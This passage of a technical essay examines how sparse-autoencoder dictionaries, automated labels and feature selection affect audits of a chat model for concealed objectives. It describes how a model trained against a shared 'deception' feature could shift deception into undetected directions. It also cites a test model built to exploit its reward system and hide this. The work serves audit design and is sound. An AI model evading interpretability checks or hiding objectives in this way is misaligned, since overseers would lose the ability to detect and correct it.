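The atlas is also limited in an audit like Larkspur's because the code $\mathbf{z}$ comes from the panel models. A shared feature activates because of what those models compute when they read the text, and Larkspur's own activations affect only the fitted decoder and the residual. If Larkspur conceals something in a particular reply, the evidence will mostly be in the residual. Auditors train a new SAE on the residual and label its features again for each audit, so Teams A and B would share the atlas but could still find different residual features because their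 seeds differ.

"Outside the panel" is also an imprecise category. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen when they were new models. Even with Qwen on the panel, it left 53%. Wu and Che report only 11.7% for Mistral in the planted-objective tests and don't reconcile this with the 59%. If the higher figures are more representative, much of the residual is ordinary content that the atlas reconstructs badly.

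Which features count as unusual also depends on the panel. In Qwen's residual, Wu and Che found features for emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. When these features were suppressed, the share of replies to social questions that used law-and-order arguments fell from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che note that the atlas might have included these features if the panel had contained models more like Qwen. Two teams with different panels could therefore disagree about whether Qwen has an unusual political slant, even if they agree about what it writes.

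Feature numbers don't match between two atlases, just as they don't between two ordinary dictionaries, so auditors would all have to use the same published atlas. Wu and Che plan to release their code. Their method also treats as normal any behaviour that all the panel models share. If every model on the panel tended to steer customers away from cheaper products, Larkspur's tendency to do the same might not appear in its residual.

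## Agreement and validity when every auditor uses the same dictionary

Suppose the supplier gives Teams A and B the same reference dictionary and the same written rules for the analysis, and both report that Larkspur conceals nothing. Both teams would have missed anything the dictionary missed, because they examined the same features, yet the second report may still make the supplier more confident.

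### What a second verdict adds

The argument against relying on such agreement has three steps:

1. Two matching verdicts are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the teams could have made different mistakes.
2. Teams that share a dictionary share its mistakes.
3. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary was right.

To put numbers on this, suppose someone has planted a hidden objective in Larkspur, and that any one dictionary captures it with probability $p = 0.6$. Both teams follow the same analysis, so a team finds the fault whenever its dictionary captures it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two teams' results, which is 0 if their dictionaries succeed and fail independently and 1 if they always do so together. Then

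$$\Pr(\text{agree}) = 1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\rho), \qquad \Pr(\text{both miss}) = (1-p)^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

| | Teams agree | Both miss the fault | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dictionaries ($\rho = 0$) | 52% | 16% | 84% |
| Partly shared errors ($\rho = 0.5$) | 76% | 28% | 72% |
| Same dictionary ($\rho = 1$) | 100% | 40% | 60% |

Sharing a dictionary raises agreement from 52% to 100%, but also raises the chance that nobody finds the fault from 16% to 40%. Better dictionaries would raise agreement without raising that chance. Two auditors whose dictionaries each capture the fault independently with probability 0.9 agree 82% of the time and both miss it 1% of the time. Auditors whose dictionaries have $p = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.625$ also agree 82% of the time, but both miss the fault 31% of the time, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

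The supplier doesn't know whether there is a fault, so it also needs to know how much each report should change its estimate of the probability of one. Suppose its initial estimate is 50%, and a dictionary wrongly indicates a fault in 10% of sound models. One report of a fault raises the probability to 86%, and a second from an independent dictionary raises it to 97%. One report of no fault lowers the probability from 50% to 31%, and a second from an independent dictionary lowers it to 16%. In either case, repeating the audit with the same dictionary leaves the probability where the first report put it.

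When audits using independent dictionaries disagree, the probability of a fault is 73%, so the supplier should treat the disagreement as a warning and investigate. It could instead count any "yes" as a fault, which would catch 84% of faults but raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 19%.

Teams that share a dictionary can still catch each other's mistakes in the analysis. Suppose the dictionary captures 60% of faults, and each team independently has a 90% chance of noticing each captured fault. One team would then find 54% of all faults on average, and two teams together would find 59%. Adding more teams would never raise this above 60%, because the remaining faults are not in the dictionary.

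### Errors that every user inherits

A dictionary's width can cause such an omission. Leask calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. A canonical dictionary would be the natural reference for every audit. To test for completeness, Leask compared dictionaries of different widths by "stitching", which adds a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which is now represented twice.

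Auditors who all use the same dictionary would all lack the features missing from it. One GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in a 768-feature dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 2.70 where the "make sure" feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose only half as much. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one.

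Wide dictionaries tend to merge concepts, so choosing the widest one doesn't solve the problem. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, using two at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own feature and use only one at a time, which is sparser. Leask found signs of this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included science, famous people and German. It explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, but a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time. Leask recommends trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task, but an audit standard that names a single dictionary fixes the width for every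 task.

The number of active features per token can also cause errors. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE with too few active features reconstructs better by mixing concepts than by keeping them apart. In its simplest example, feature A is active alone on 40% of inputs, A and B are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE can use only one feature at a time. If it uses A's true direction, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average loss of 0.4. A direction made from 0.6 parts A and 0.4 parts B is slightly wrong on both groups, but its average loss is only 0.154, so training favours the mixture.

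In a simplified setting, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the loss when the SAE is allowed too few active features. In one experiment, an SAE started at the correct dictionary with slightly too few active features, and training moved it away. Retraining with a new seed would not protect an auditor from this error, though different seeds might mix features differently.

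Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B should have about 200 to 250 active features, but most of the public dictionaries they surveyed have fewer than 100. If they are right, many reference dictionaries mix concepts that a model keeps separate. They base their estimate on two measures. The first is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of features in a dictionary, which rises when many features contain the same unwanted component. In artificial data, this average was lowest at the true number of active features. The second is how well 16 features predict known properties of a text, which peaked at about the same point.

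Neither sign is conclusive. On another layer of the same model, the average cosine stayed nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust it more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. Earlier work also points to fewer active features for at least one task. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for Gemma Scope features that detect a word's first letter and found the cleanest ones in dictionaries with 25 to 100 active features, depending on the layer. They caution against reading an optimum from this because the results varied by letter.

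If the higher estimate is right, using it would reduce agreement between seeds, because TopK dictionaries agree less when more features are active. A standards body that chose the sparsity level for repeatability could get features that recur more often but describe the model less accurately.

Absorption can also leave gaps in features that look reliable. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6,510 activates on most words that start with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word, 1,085, activates instead. Feature 1,085 has only about a fifth of feature 6,510's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the activation vector. Ablating feature 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", and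 the effect vanished when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature.

The sparsity rule rewards this arrangement because one active feature can represent what would otherwise take two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four artificial features, one active on 25% of inputs and another on 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all of them perfectly. When the rarer one occurred only together with the more common one, the SAE still learned the common feature's direction but did not activate that feature whenever the rarer one was active, a fifth of the times it should have. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

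The Larkspur teams' reference dictionary might have a "withholding information" feature that works well on most subjects but has been absorbed by a feature for electricity tariffs. The "withholding information" feature would then not activate on the tariff questions, which are the ones that matter. Both teams would count no activations above the threshold, and ablating the inactive feature would change nothing, so both would wrongly answer "no".

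### Why good scores don't rule these errors out

The publisher of a reference dictionary would normally test it before release, but a dictionary can score well without having found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE the correct width and number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. SAEs like these would probably miss a hidden objective that affects few replies.

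When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3. An auditor who looked only at the variance explained would have had little reason to suspect that BatchTopK had missed the rest. The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The gap may be smaller in real models, since TopK and BatchTopK had almost the same stability on GPT-2.

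The partly random SAEs in the same study came close to fully trained ones on labels, prediction and editing, and they also reconstructed activations well. When every direction was kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value, a JumpReLU SAE still explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 85% for an unrestricted one. The researchers attribute the prediction scores partly to size, since some of 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. An audit that picks the one feature that best separates two sets of prompts also benefits from such chance matches. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

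Labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a set of texts. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained models were similar.

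One explanation is that the input text already has a sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve. A random network gives the word "invoice" nearly the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn an "invoice" feature with an accurate label. Consistent with this, label scores dropped to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. But features in the later layers of trained models activated on a wider variety of tokens than those in random models, which stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average label scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models.

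Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one, since the share of stable features fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2. Agreement between independently trained dictionaries is therefore some evidence of validity. Two teams that share one dictionary can't run this test, because they would agree just as well if the dictionary came from a random model. Even passing the test doesn't establish validity, since errors caused by the training settings can recur with every seed.

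### Dictionaries that the developer supplies or trains against

The errors described so far are accidental, but a developer can also influence what auditors find with a shared dictionary. Even if a developer chooses honestly among several dictionaries for its own model, for instance by picking the one with the best reconstruction, it may release one that lacks an important feature.

Training a model against a known dictionary is potentially worse. Suppose a developer penalises its model whenever a "deception" feature activates. The model can reduce the penalty by deceiving less or by representing deception in directions that the feature doesn't detect, and the dictionary gives the same clean result either way. A developer that repeatedly checks versions of a model with one dictionary and releases the version with the lowest score creates a weaker form of the same pressure. In the earlier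 example, $p$ could fall from 0.6 to 0.1 for every user of that dictionary at once, and they would agree more confidently than before. The size of this effect would have to be measured for each model.

Auditors can reduce the risk by training a new dictionary after the developer has fixed the model's final weights. If the model is closed, they can choose the dictionary's seed, width and sparsity and have the developer train it. They can publish the dictionary after the audit so others can check their work, but should then assume developers may train later models against it. A new dictionary is not a complete safeguard, because a model that has learned to avoid one dictionary's features might also be harder to read with others.

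### The case for a common dictionary

Supporters of a common dictionary can reply that shared errors are easier to find and correct. Chanin and colleagues could report the gap in feature 6,510 because Gemma Scope is public, and anyone who uses that dictionary can now allow for it. If every audit firm trained a private dictionary, each dictionary would have its own gaps, and few outsiders would look for them.

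Some shared errors have no simple correction. Chanin and colleagues found that changing an SAE's width or sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data, SAEs that began training with far too few active features still had many wrong features after that number was raised to the correct value. Further training may therefore not repair a released dictionary. Retraining from scratch might, but it would change the feature numbers and labels that earlier audits cited, so the publisher would need to keep the old versions available.

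A better reason for having a common dictionary is to compare audits of different model versions. Suppose the "withholding information" feature passes the threshold on 34 tariff questions in January's version of Larkspur and on 12 in June's. The drop suggests that the model changed if both counts come from the same dictionary, but otherwise it could be due to the difference between dictionaries. A feature that misses some cases can still show a trend, provided it misses about the same share each time. Further fine-tuning can change that share, so a falling count doesn't prove that Larkspur withholds less information.

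A common dictionary is therefore well suited to tracking a model over time and finding out why two teams disagree. It is much less suited to supporting, on its own, a conclusion that the model has no fault, because a fault the dictionary can't represent looks the same as no fault.

### Adding a fresh seed or a second method

The supplier could keep the reference dictionary for comparison and add a check whose errors are likely to differ. The easiest thing to change is the seed. Suppose the training settings hide a quarter of faults from every seed, and each seed captures 80% of the rest. A single dictionary still captures 60% of faults. Adding a second seed raises this to 72%, not the 84% that independent dictionaries would give, and no number of seeds can exceed 75%. This case corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$ in the first table. To find the remaining quarter, the team has to change the settings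 or the method.

A linear probe is a simple alternative that classifies text using a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, with weights learned from labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues trained such probes to detect first letters, and the best feature in each Gemma Scope dictionary performed worse than the probes. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labels for this exact task and the SAEs had no labels. But it also shows that the activation vectors contained the information even where the dictionary's feature missed it.

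| Error in the reference dictionary | Fresh seed, same settings | New width and sparsity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed happened to miss the feature | Likely to reveal it | Likely | Likely |
| The dictionary is too narrow | Unlikely | Likely, if wider | Likely |
| Too few active features mix concepts | Unlikely | Likely, if more are active | Likely |
| A narrower feature absorbed the relevant one | Possible | Possible | Likely |
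| The audit uses the wrong layer or prompts | No | No | No |

The entries for probes assume good labelled examples, which would be hard to get for Larkspur. A team could instruct the original chat model to conceal facts and train a probe on its replies, but the probe might learn to detect the instruction instead of the concealment. If both teams used the same flawed examples, they would again share an error. Unlike a probe, which finds only what its trainer thought to look for, a dictionary can also reveal a concern that nobody had listed.

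Using both methods can reveal a disagreement and also explain it. If the probe indicates concealment on tariff questions where the reference feature is inactive, the team can list the features that are active there and check which of them point partly in the probe's direction. If the electricity-tariff feature does, the team can ablate it, then remove its component along the probe's direction and ablate what remains. If the first ablation makes Larkspur mention the cheaper tariff and the second doesn't, absorption probably caused the reference dictionary's negative result.

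## Variation from automated labels and feature selection

Even if both teams auditing Larkspur load the same dictionary file, they still have to label its features, choose which ones to examine and turn the results into a verdict. Suppose one feature activates when Larkspur leaves the tariff out of a reply. Team A's software might label it "withholding information", while Team B's might label it "polite changes of subject". In that case, only Team A would follow it up.

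### How a language model labels a feature

Automated labelling usually takes four steps:

1. Run the audited model and the dictionary on a body of text and record where the feature activates.
2. Draw a sample of passages, usually from those with the strongest activations.
3. Give the sample to a language model (the labelling model), which describes in a sentence or two what the passages have in common.
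4. Give the label and a set of passages to a scoring model, which predicts where the feature is active. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

Four kinds of score are common:

- For simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- For detection, it decides which whole passages activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
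- For fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- For purity, it rates how clearly each passage expresses the labelled concept. The score is high if the strongest activations fall on passages that do express it.

### How much label scores depend on arbitrary choices

To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept the dictionary fixed and changed one part of the labelling process at a time. They used BatchTopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M and for Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They made four kinds of change:

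- the text: the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code;
- the draw: five random samples of ten passages from the 100 with the strongest activations;
- the labelling model: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To summarise the results, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

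$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the condition changes. If the variance between features is 0.04, the ICC is 0.8 when a new draw adds a variance of 0.01 and 0.2 when it adds 0.16. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for different features.

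Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label barely affected its score, except in fuzzing. Drawing new passages from the same text affected it far more, although auditors would rarely think of the draw as a choice. Low agreement between texts is less worrying in principle, because a feature for legal citations should score differently on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are similar enough that specialised features are an unlikely explanation.

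The values for detection may be low partly because the test was short. Each feature had at most ten active passages and ten inactive ones, and the scoring model answered yes or no, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation across features in the draw experiment. A single answer could therefore move a feature far up or down the ranking. Testing each label on more passages would probably raise the ICC.

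The values for simulation and purity under a new draw may partly come from a fault in the experiment. The average simulation score across all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws, and ordering the five draws by average score gave the same order on Apertus. With more than 150 features per model, independent random draws should have had nearly equal averages. Something shared by all features within a draw, perhaps a random seed that picked the same ranks for every feature, probably shifted their scores together, which the ICC counts as disagreement.

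A uniform shift cannot change which features score highest, so the rankings are a useful check. The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap compares the $k$ best-scoring features under two conditions, $A$ and $B$:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_k^A \cap T_k^B|}{|T_k^A \cup T_k^B|}$$

where $T_k^A$ is the list from condition $A$. Two lists of ten with five features in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Dividing by the overlap expected from random lists, $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ features, gives the lift, which is 1 at chance.

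| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7, 1.0 | 4.3, 9.2 | 2.8, 1.7 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8, 1.0 | 2.1, 1.0 | 6.2, 4.5 | 1.7, 2.2 |
| Labelling model | 12.2, 6.1 | 2.6, 6.1 | 8.6, 8.6 | 20.8, 3.8 |
| Wording | 28.2, 43.8 | 42.9, 43.8 | 9.3, 12.1 | 42.9, 30.2 |

With 239 Pythia features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, and one shared feature gives a lift of about 2.5. Under a new draw, the simulation, detection and purity lists therefore shared at most about one feature, while the fuzzing lists shared two or three. The researchers suggest treating a lift below 2 as a warning, but this is lenient, since two lists of ten that share only one feature would pass.

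Detection scores have a good ICC when the labelling model changes, but on Pythia the two labelling models' top-ten lists shared only about one feature. Ties may explain this. Because scores move in steps of 0.05, many features are tied near the cut-off, and small changes in score can alter which ones make the list.

An auditor who keeps only "well-labelled" features could therefore lose the relevant one through an unlucky draw. Checking that the labels look alike would not reveal this. In the draw experiment, one Pythia feature got five nearly identical labels about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Most of that variation must have come from something other than the labels, probably the passages used for scoring.

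A feature's label can change with the dataset used to produce it. One Apertus feature was labeled as titles and headings on the Pile, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. A Larkspur team that labels features using general web text may get a different description from a team that uses customer conversations, even if neither makes a mistake.

Many features activate in too few passages to provide a full sample. The researchers used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each text, or 320,000 tokens. On the Pile, only 143 of 258 Pythia features and 130 of 244 Apertus features activated in at least ten passages. If Team A's "withholding information" feature activated on one token in 100,000, it would activate about three times in 320,000 tokens, and its label would be based on those three passages.

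The paper's main conclusion is that these choices together explain more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design does. Differences between three designs accounted for at most 15% of the variation, and usually far less. The text and the table give different percentages (59% and 50%, for example, for the draw's share of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores), so the figures are reliable only as rough estimates. The comparison is also uneven, because it measures the combined effect of four choices against the effect of one. But most papers that compare SAE designs by label score use a single draw, so the warning is still justified.

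### Rescoring a fixed dictionary

Average scores are much steadier than scores for single features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 features, changing only the tests' random seed. The last column shows the smallest gap between two dictionaries' scores, with one run each, that is significant at the 95% level.

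| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Predicting a property of a text from one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| The same, from five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Removing a spurious correlation (ablating 10 features) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| The same (ablating 500) | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Changing one class without affecting others (ablating 50) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

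The label score is an average over 1,000 features. When Chanin scored the same features repeatedly, the standard deviation of the average was only 0.002. If the errors of different features are independent, each feature's own score could still vary by about 0.06 between runs. A stable average therefore doesn't show that a single label is reliable enough for an auditor to depend on.

Chanin recommends dropping two of the tests. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well ablating features, such as those related to gender, corrects a biased classifier of professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. On several SAEs, these scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data with known features, a perfect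 dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP scores at the standard setting had a correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary with a pooled one. The pooled dictionary scored slightly lower on SCR and TPP, but these differences are probably within the noise that Chanin measured on another GPT-2 dictionary, and neither test is a good guide to quality. Of the four differences in the comparison, only the gain in label accuracy clearly exceeds the noise.

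Labels describe when a feature activates, so an auditor cannot use even an excellent label to predict what ablating the feature will do. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature activated on the same tokens as before but added another feature's direction. The label score stayed at 0.790, but the score on a test that uses features to edit one fact about something without changing others fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

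### Labels that fit many features and scores that ignore the label

A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* and found that experts had given them only 235 different labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other.

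McCann also measures how much a label narrows the search. Picking one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.5$ bits. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, which left 2.85 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among seven features.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an audit. The features came from two models and many layers, and most of the common labels concern grammar, so the collection seems to cover a narrow subject in great detail. But even within one layer, ten features shared the label "she". McCann argues that machine-written labels are duplicated at least as often, since they tend to be short and generic, but does not measure this.

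For the Larkspur teams, a search for "withholding information" could return several features, and each team might pick a different one. Reports should therefore cite feature numbers as well as labels. To test whether a label is specific enough, McCann proposes discrimination scoring. The scoring model is given two texts, one that activates the feature but not a similar neighbour and one that activates only the neighbour, and picks the one that fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, even if its detection score is high.

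The passages used for scoring can also reveal the correct answer without the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the feature activated most strongly on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked got 97.9% right, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

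Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the software had placed the marks in inactive passages at random, the rule would have scored 88.0% and would not have been clearly better than the language models. However, a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, reached 96.9%.

The scoring models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few passages where it differed from the right answer. Chen also scored 49 features with a commercial decision model, both on the stored passages and on passages cut at random places. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two rankings of the features were similar, with a correlation of 0.73. The randomly cut passages were also longer and contained a different mix of texts, so the shortcut may not explain the whole fall.

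Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label. A team can also shuffle the labels between features and score them again. On the randomly cut passages, shuffling lowered the average from 0.331 to 0.013, which is good evidence that the scores depended on the labels. Neither check shows that the audited model has learned anything, because labels for a model with random weights can also score well.

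### Selecting features

The rule for ranking features can matter as much as the labels. An independent researcher looked for features associated with concealment in a public test model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it does so. Each of the 3,573 prompts had one reply that concealed the objective and one that admitted it. For each reply, the researcher averaged the layer 50 activation vectors over all tokens, passed the average through a public SAE with 65,536 features, and tested each feature for a difference between the two kinds of reply.

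The table shows four of the features. Each difference is the feature's average activation on concealing replies minus its average activation on admitting replies. The last column comes from running the same replies through the original Llama model.

| Feature | Difference in the test model | p-value | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.001 | 0.0283 |
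| 33404 | 0.0168 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0015 |

Ranking these features by the size of the difference puts 53054 first, while ranking by p-value puts 6725 first. A team looking for what the additional training introduced could choose 33404, which showed no difference in the original model. All three rules are defensible, but if a protocol keeps only one feature, three teams using different rules would each keep a different one.

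The examples that activated the features give some reason for caution. Feature 53054 often activated on replies that opened with praise for the question, and 6725 on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". These are ways to avoid an answer, but a model can use them without concealing anything. Features 53054 and 57634 also separated the same replies in the original model, which had no hidden objective, so these two respond at least partly to the wording. The researcher did not ablate any of the features, so the results are only correlations.

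#### Correcting for many comparisons

With 65,536 features, about 3,300 would pass a 5% significance test by chance if none were really connected to concealment. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05 / 65,536, or about 0.00000076. The researcher reports that 43 features passed, but one of the five printed as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the threshold. In the description, the tests compare the two replies to each prompt as pairs, while the published code treats the replies as unrelated. Another team could get a different count of passing features from the same activations by following the description instead of the code.

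A strict correction can also discard a real feature. Suppose a feature in Larkspur's 16,384-feature dictionary activates on 15 of the 100 tariff questions and on none of the other 100. Its p-value in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two counts, is about 0.00003. This is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000003, so the feature would be discarded. If the team had named 20 candidate features in advance, including this one, the threshold would be 0.0025 and the feature would pass.

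Selection also exaggerates the chosen feature's performance. Among 16,384 features whose scores are independent random noise, the best will score about four standard deviations above average. A team that chooses and tests a feature on the same prompts will mistake some of this luck for evidence. It can avoid this by choosing the feature on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half.

#### Pooling over tokens

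A reply contains many tokens, so the team has to combine each feature's activations into one number. Suppose feature X has an activation of 4 on one token of a 50-token reply and zero on the rest, while feature Y has 0.5 on every token. Averaging gives 0.08 for X and 0.5 for Y, so a team using the average would choose Y. Taking the maximum gives 4 for X and 0.5 for Y, so a team using that method would choose X.

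The choice of tokens can make a signal disappear. The researcher found the 43 features by looking at the replies alone, but the signal vanished when the averages covered whole conversations. One likely reason is dilution. If the earlier conversation adds 450 tokens on which feature X is inactive, the feature's average falls from 0.08 to 0.008, while differences between conversations add noise. The published code also keeps only the first 512 tokens of each text. If the researcher used the same limit for whole conversations, the longer ones would have lost part or all of the final reply.

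Averaging the activation vectors before running the SAE is another choice. In an average over 50 tokens, a feature that is strongly active on only one token shrinks to a fiftieth of its strength there, and may then fall below the SAE's threshold. Running the SAE on each token and then averaging the features would keep it. For Larkspur, where the decision to leave out the tariff might show on only a few tokens, the order of these steps could determine the verdict.

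### What an audit protocol has to fix

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for label scores that covers the text, how passages are sampled, the number of draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. An audit protocol must also fix everything between the labels and the verdict. The Larkspur teams could write their protocol as follows.

| Choice | What to write down | Larkspur example |
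|---|---|---|
| Model and dictionary | Exact versions, layer and dictionary file | The released model and one named file |
| Prompts | The texts, or the rule for writing them | 100 tariff questions and 100 others, half for selection and half for the verdict |
| Pooling | Which tokens count, and how to combine them | Highest activation on the tokens of the reply |
| Ranking | Statistic, correction, ties, number of features kept | Largest difference in the share of replies above the threshold; lowest feature number wins ties; keep one |
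| Labels | Text, sampling, labelling and scoring models, and what the labels are for | Five draws from customer conversations, only to describe the chosen feature |
| Threshold | Calibration texts and percentile | 99th percentile on 10,000 ordinary replies |
| Intervention | Strength, tokens and settings for generating replies | Subtract the feature's full contribution on every token of the reply |
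| Decision rule | Results that count as yes, no or inconclusive | Yes if at least 10 of 50 held-out tariff questions pass and ablation makes at least 5 more replies mention the tariff; no if neither holds; otherwise inconclusive |

The teams use labels only to describe the feature, because a filter based on label scores would depend heavily on the draw. To search by label instead, they would also have to fix the search terms, since "secrecy" and "deception" can lead to different features.

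Even a detailed protocol leaves room for interpretation. For "Mention the tariff", one team might count a reply that refers vaguely to other plans, and the other team might not. The protocol should include a few borderline replies with the correct decision for each. Having two people apply it to the same ten replies before the audit would reveal many of these ambiguities.

### Fixing one variant or running them all

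A team could instead run every reasonable variant of the analysis. Three ways of pooling, three ranking rules, two thresholds and two ranges of tokens already give 36 variants. Mahale did the same kind of analysis for circuits on a much larger scale, with 15,840 combinations.

If the protocol fixes one variant, two teams with the same dictionary and prompts will agree almost automatically, but their agreement doesn't show whether the verdict depends on that variant. If only 5 of the 36 variants return yes and the protocol specifies one of them, both teams will report yes. Running all 36 would show that the finding is fragile. If 31 had returned yes, the supplier could at least rule out an unusual setting as the explanation.

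The share of variants that return yes is not the probability that Larkspur conceals something. All 36 variants use the same dictionary, so any gap in it affects all of them. The share also depends on which variants the team lists, since adding three nearly identical ways of pooling would give that approach more weight. Two teams could draw up different lists and report different shares, so the protocol has to fix the list too.

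As with seeds, running many variants is risky if the team can choose its favourite afterwards. Variants that share their data make many of the same errors, but the chance that at least one of 36 variants produces a wrong yes could still be far higher than the chance for a single variant.

It is probably better to name one variant in advance to decide the verdict and publish the results of the others beside it. The protocol can also state that the verdict becomes inconclusive if most of the other variants disagree with the named one. Most variants only re-rank activations the team has already computed, so they add little work until the team has to ablate more features.

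### When the fault is unexpected

A protocol written to find one fault will usually miss others. Suppose Larkspur mentions the cheaper tariff whenever it should, but gives worse advice to customers who say they are behind on their bills. The tariff protocol would return "no", which is correct for its question, but the supplier might take it to mean that Larkspur has no faults.

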